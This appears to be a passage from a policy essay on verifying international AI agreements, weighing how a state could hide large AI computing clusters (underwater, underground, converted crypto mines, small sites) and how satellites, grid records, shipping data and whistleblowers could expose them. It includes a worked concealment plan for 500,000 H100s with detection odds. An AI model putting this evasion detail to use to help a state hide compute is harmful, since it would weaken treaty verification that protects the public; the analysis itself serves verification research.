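The size of the smallest data center that satellites can identify is uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit at roughly 10 MW, based on a single test that the researcher Joshua Clymer ran on an image classifier. The classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW and missed all four below. The largest of those four was 3.2 MW, so the test included nothing close to the 6 MW sites in the 20-site case. Searching a whole country is also harder than recognizing known data centers, because even a low false-alarm rate could leave thousands of factories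 and hospitals to check.

### Heat from small and buried sites

Thermal images can show whether a building is in use, which ordinary images often can't. Epoch sometimes uses thermal images from drones, but flying a drone over a site requires either permission or secrecy.

Satellites can observe a site without permission, but many have poor thermal resolution. Each thermal pixel from Landsat 8, an American satellite, covers about 100 by 100 metres. The five chillers at a 6 MW site occupy about 125 square metres, or 1.25% of a pixel. If their surfaces were 20°C warmer than their surroundings, they would raise the pixel's average temperature by only 0.25°C, which is less than the difference between a dark roof and a pale one. If all 95 chillers at the single large site stood together in one pixel, they would raise its average by nearly 5°C.

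Newer satellites are much sharper. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite, takes thermal images by day and night at a resolution of 3.5 metres, so one chiller would fill about two pixels. But hospitals and supermarkets have chillers too. Repeated images on winter nights could narrow the list of possible sites, because an office building needs little cooling then, while a training cluster needs almost as much as in summer.

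A cluster hidden underground still has to get rid of its heat. Removing 120 MW with air that warms by 15°C would take about 6,700 cubic metres of air per second. At 10 metres per second, that requires shafts with a combined area of about 670 square metres. Water is far more practical, since about 3 tonnes per second would be enough with a 10°C rise. A monitor looking for a buried site should therefore check the ground above and also look for unexplained warm water in rivers, lakes and coastal outfalls near mines and tunnels.

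### Grid data and its limits

Utility records can reveal a site whose cooling equipment isn't visible, because its load stays high day and night. But crypto mines and smelters have similar loads, and Koopmanschap and Barten add telephone exchanges, refrigerated warehouses and factories that run continuously.

A government can compile a list of such customers. The US Energy Information Administration, for example, has identified 137 American crypto mines with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW. Smaller loads are harder to list. Estimates cited by Koopmanschap and Barten suggest the world has 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, while ordinary commercial customers of around 0.1 MW number in the millions.

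The main limit is still access to the utility's records, since the utility may answer to the state hiding the cluster. A monitor without those records can trace high-voltage lines in satellite images and check what each one supplies. That should work for a 120 MW site on the grid, but it won't help with 6 MW sites on local circuits or a large site that generates its own electricity from gas.

### What it would take to hide a cluster underwater

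Hiding a site from one detection method often creates work that another can detect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of a hypothetical seabed data center. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) later examined that example at a scale of 100,000 H100-equivalents in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*

They find that powering and cooling an underwater cluster would be manageable. They allow 150–200 MW, more than the 120 MW in the running example, partly to cover network switches and denser chips. At 2 MW per sealed capsule, the cluster would need 75 to 100 capsules spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. No independently verified underwater data center has capsules that powerful, and Microsoft's best-known test unit drew 240 kW.

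Once running, the underwater cluster would be very hard to detect from above. At a depth of about 35 metres, a current of 0.17 metres per second would keep surface warming below 0.3°C, which is within normal variation. Most open coastal water moves faster than that. The heat would be most visible in calm lakes and sheltered bays, where building in secret looks easiest, because the surface there could warm by 0.7°C to 2.4°C.

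Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of the transformers, but probably only within 5 to 20 km. The monitor would therefore usually have to place them inside the state's territorial waters, which extend about 22 km from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations produce a similar hum, so the monitor would still have to send an underwater vehicle to check the source.

Construction would be much easier to notice. Only about 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle the power cables such a site needs. Commercial ships broadcast their identity and position, and radar satellites can find a ship that has switched its transmitter off. Shipyards with experience building submarines or similar pressure vessels would probably make the capsules, and analysts already watch many of those yards.

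Maintenance could expose the site again. While training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Software can route work around many faults, but some need a person to clean or reconnect a cable. The operator of an underwater data center would have to install a lot of spare equipment or keep sending ships to the same place.

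Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would find it easier to hide a cluster underground or in an ordinary industrial building. That seems right, although their best evidence for detection comes from the construction period. A cable laid before the agreement, or as part of a wind farm, might never attract attention.

### Builders, electricians and researchers

Every method of hiding a data center needs people. Microsoft's 369 MW facility in Wisconsin took nearly 10,000 construction workers. At the same ratio, a new site with 100 MW of computers might take about 2,700. Converting an existing building would take fewer, and splitting the same capacity across twenty small sites might take more because each needs its own crew.

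These people know different things. An electrician knows the address and roughly how much power the building can use. A chiller manufacturer's engineer knows that the equipment is running and that the building gives off far more heat than a warehouse should. The technicians who install the servers recognize the chips. Researchers know what the chips are for, but if they work remotely, they may not know where the chips are. An investigator may need several of these witnesses to establish both location and purpose.

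*Verifying International Agreements on AI* rates whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and almost ready to use, with plenty of precedent, but says their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. If 500 people know enough to report a violation, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of doing so in a year, there is a 39% chance that at least one will. With 2,000 people, the chance rises to 86%.

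The assumption of independence overstates the monitor's chance of detection. A security service would choose loyal staff, threaten all of them with the same punishment, and keep most of them from learning the purpose of their work. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, and most of them didn't know what they were making. Germany and Japan never learned much about it, but the Soviet Union did because a few scientists who understood the work chose to help the Soviets.

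Researchers can also reveal a project when they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he told Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Scher and Thiergart list monitoring researchers' employment as one of their methods. Such monitoring would have been more informative in the past, because companies now keep much of their AI research secret, but if several specialists in low-communication training disappeared, that would still be worth investigating.

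Inspectors could also interview staff under the agreement, preferably without government officials in the room. Such interviews are hard to arrange. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to take Iraqi scientists and their families abroad for interviews, but the inspectors had taken nobody by the time they left Iraq in March 2003.

National intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the suspected state's consent, but they may be unwilling to reveal how they got it. Other parties then have to take the accusation on trust, which few governments would do after the US wrongly claimed that Iraq's aluminium tubes were for uranium centrifuges. Intelligence is therefore most useful to a monitor when it supplies an address that inspectors can visit.

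### How much computing power a state could hide

The fullest quantitative estimate comes from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. Under its recommended course, Plan A, AI far more capable than people arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) praises the forecasting record of the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, for 2021 to 2025. That is some reason to take the work seriously, but nobody has a track record of forecasting hidden data centers.

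The group's supplement on covert projects estimates that if China started diverting chips a year before the deal, it could hold between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power when the deal began, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This 80% interval assumes that China runs the diversion competently and that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently.

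In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. Given that total, the interval is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The group's median was 1.5 million before accounting for detection. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000.

The estimate concerns "unambiguous evidence", so American analysts might strongly suspect a covert project of this size even if they could not prove it. A less competent monitor could miss more than 1.4%.

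A one-year head start may also be too short to get new power transformers. A state that started so late would have to rely mainly on converted sites, declared campuses and small sites, unless a domestic factory moved its order ahead of others.

The group says it is unsure of these figures. Its members had different intuitions while writing, and they expect that more work could improve the analysis a lot. They worry less about 500,000 hidden chips than one might expect, because they think AI progress depends heavily on computing power. About half of the scenario's 200 million chips go to AI research and development, which gives the open projects 200 times as much computing power as the covert one. Plan A lets the world's computing capacity grow while slowing research into better algorithms, partly because new algorithms can leak to a covert project and new chips mostly can't.

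A breakthrough in algorithms would undermine the argument that a small covert project is tolerable. Critics responding to AI Futures Project argue that researchers may discover a method efficient enough to produce extremely capable AI on modest hardware. Ordinary progress could have a similar effect more slowly. If the computing needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, a covert project with a 200-fold disadvantage in computing could match what the open projects had been able to do a little under five years before, provided it kept up with the best methods. This seems to be the argument's most serious weakness, and better satellites wouldn't fix it.

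Other critics think the group worries too much. They argue that governments frightened enough of AI to sign such a deal would be too frightened to cheat. One of them puts the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project above 70%, but offers no calculation. Fear might also lead a government to cheat if it believed its rival was already cheating.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that Plan A builds up a huge stock of chips, the "dry tinder", that a government could quickly turn to forbidden research. To deter that, each country would put nearly all its data centers where the other could destroy them, and its chips would need regular permission from the other country to keep running. Forethought doubts that either side could detect violations quickly and reliably enough for this to work. Hidden chips make the problem worse, because a country can't destroy a data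 center it hasn't found.

### A combined case with 500,000 H100s

Suppose a state combines all the options to hide 500,000 H100s. The table below uses the same proportions as before and is based on 143 MW for each converted mine, since conversion wastes some of the power connection.

| Part | Sites | H100s | Power | Likeliest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converted crypto mines | 2 | 200,000 | 286 MW | Chillers and fibre at old mines; mining income that stops |
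| New site with stockpiled equipment | 1 | 100,000 | 120 MW | Construction, cooling yard and substation in satellite images |
| Declared campuses | 6 | 100,000 | 120 MW | Unexplained power at inspectors' meters |
| Small sites | 20 | 100,000 | 120 MW | Matching orders of chillers and transformers; staff |
| Total | 29 | 500,000 | 646 MW | |

Five new sites of 120 MW would have needed 15 power transformers. This plan needs only the three that the state bought before the agreement, so it barely appears in the records that monitors can trace most easily.

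The six declared campuses are the weakest part of the plan, because inspectors with good meters would almost certainly get an alarm from at least one of them. A careful evader facing such meters would leave the campuses out and either settle for 400,000 chips or convert a third mine.

Nobody knows the real chance of discovering the others, but suppose that in one year a monitor has a 20% chance of finding each mine, a 30% chance of finding the new site and a 5% chance of finding each small site, all independent. The chance that every site stays hidden is then 0.8² × 0.7 × 0.95²⁰, or about 16%. The monitor would have an 84% chance of finding at least one site, but on average it would find only about 75,000 of the 400,000 chips. To find the rest, it would need leads from staff, serial numbers or shared suppliers.

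The state is unlikely to run out of money first. At Epoch AI's average of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, 500 MW of computers would cost about $19 billion, including $13 billion for servers and networks. That is a lot for a secret programme but affordable for a large country. Electricity isn't scarce on this scale either. China uses more than 10,000 terawatt-hours a year, an average of over 1,100 GW, and 646 MW is less than 0.06% of that.

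The power and cooling equipment would be harder to get, mainly because of its long lead times. But if the three power transformers were going to arrive too late, the state could convert another mine instead.

If the agreement controls new production, chips are the first thing a country hiding a data center would run out of. Before the agreement starts, a country with its own chip factories or a large cloud industry might set aside 500,000 H100-equivalents within a year, which would be only 0.25% of the 200 million in the scenario. Afterwards, the country can't easily replace them. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because of its size and complexity, and expect that to remain true for some years. If 5% of the hidden chips failed each year, the country would have about 387,000 left after five years and 299,000 after ten.

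At the rate of improvement that Scher and Thiergart cite, chips three years newer than the H100 could provide 500,000 H100-equivalents using only about 146 MW, roughly one large converted mine. The state would need far fewer chillers, sites and workers, but it would still have to obtain every chip before the agreement cut off the supply.
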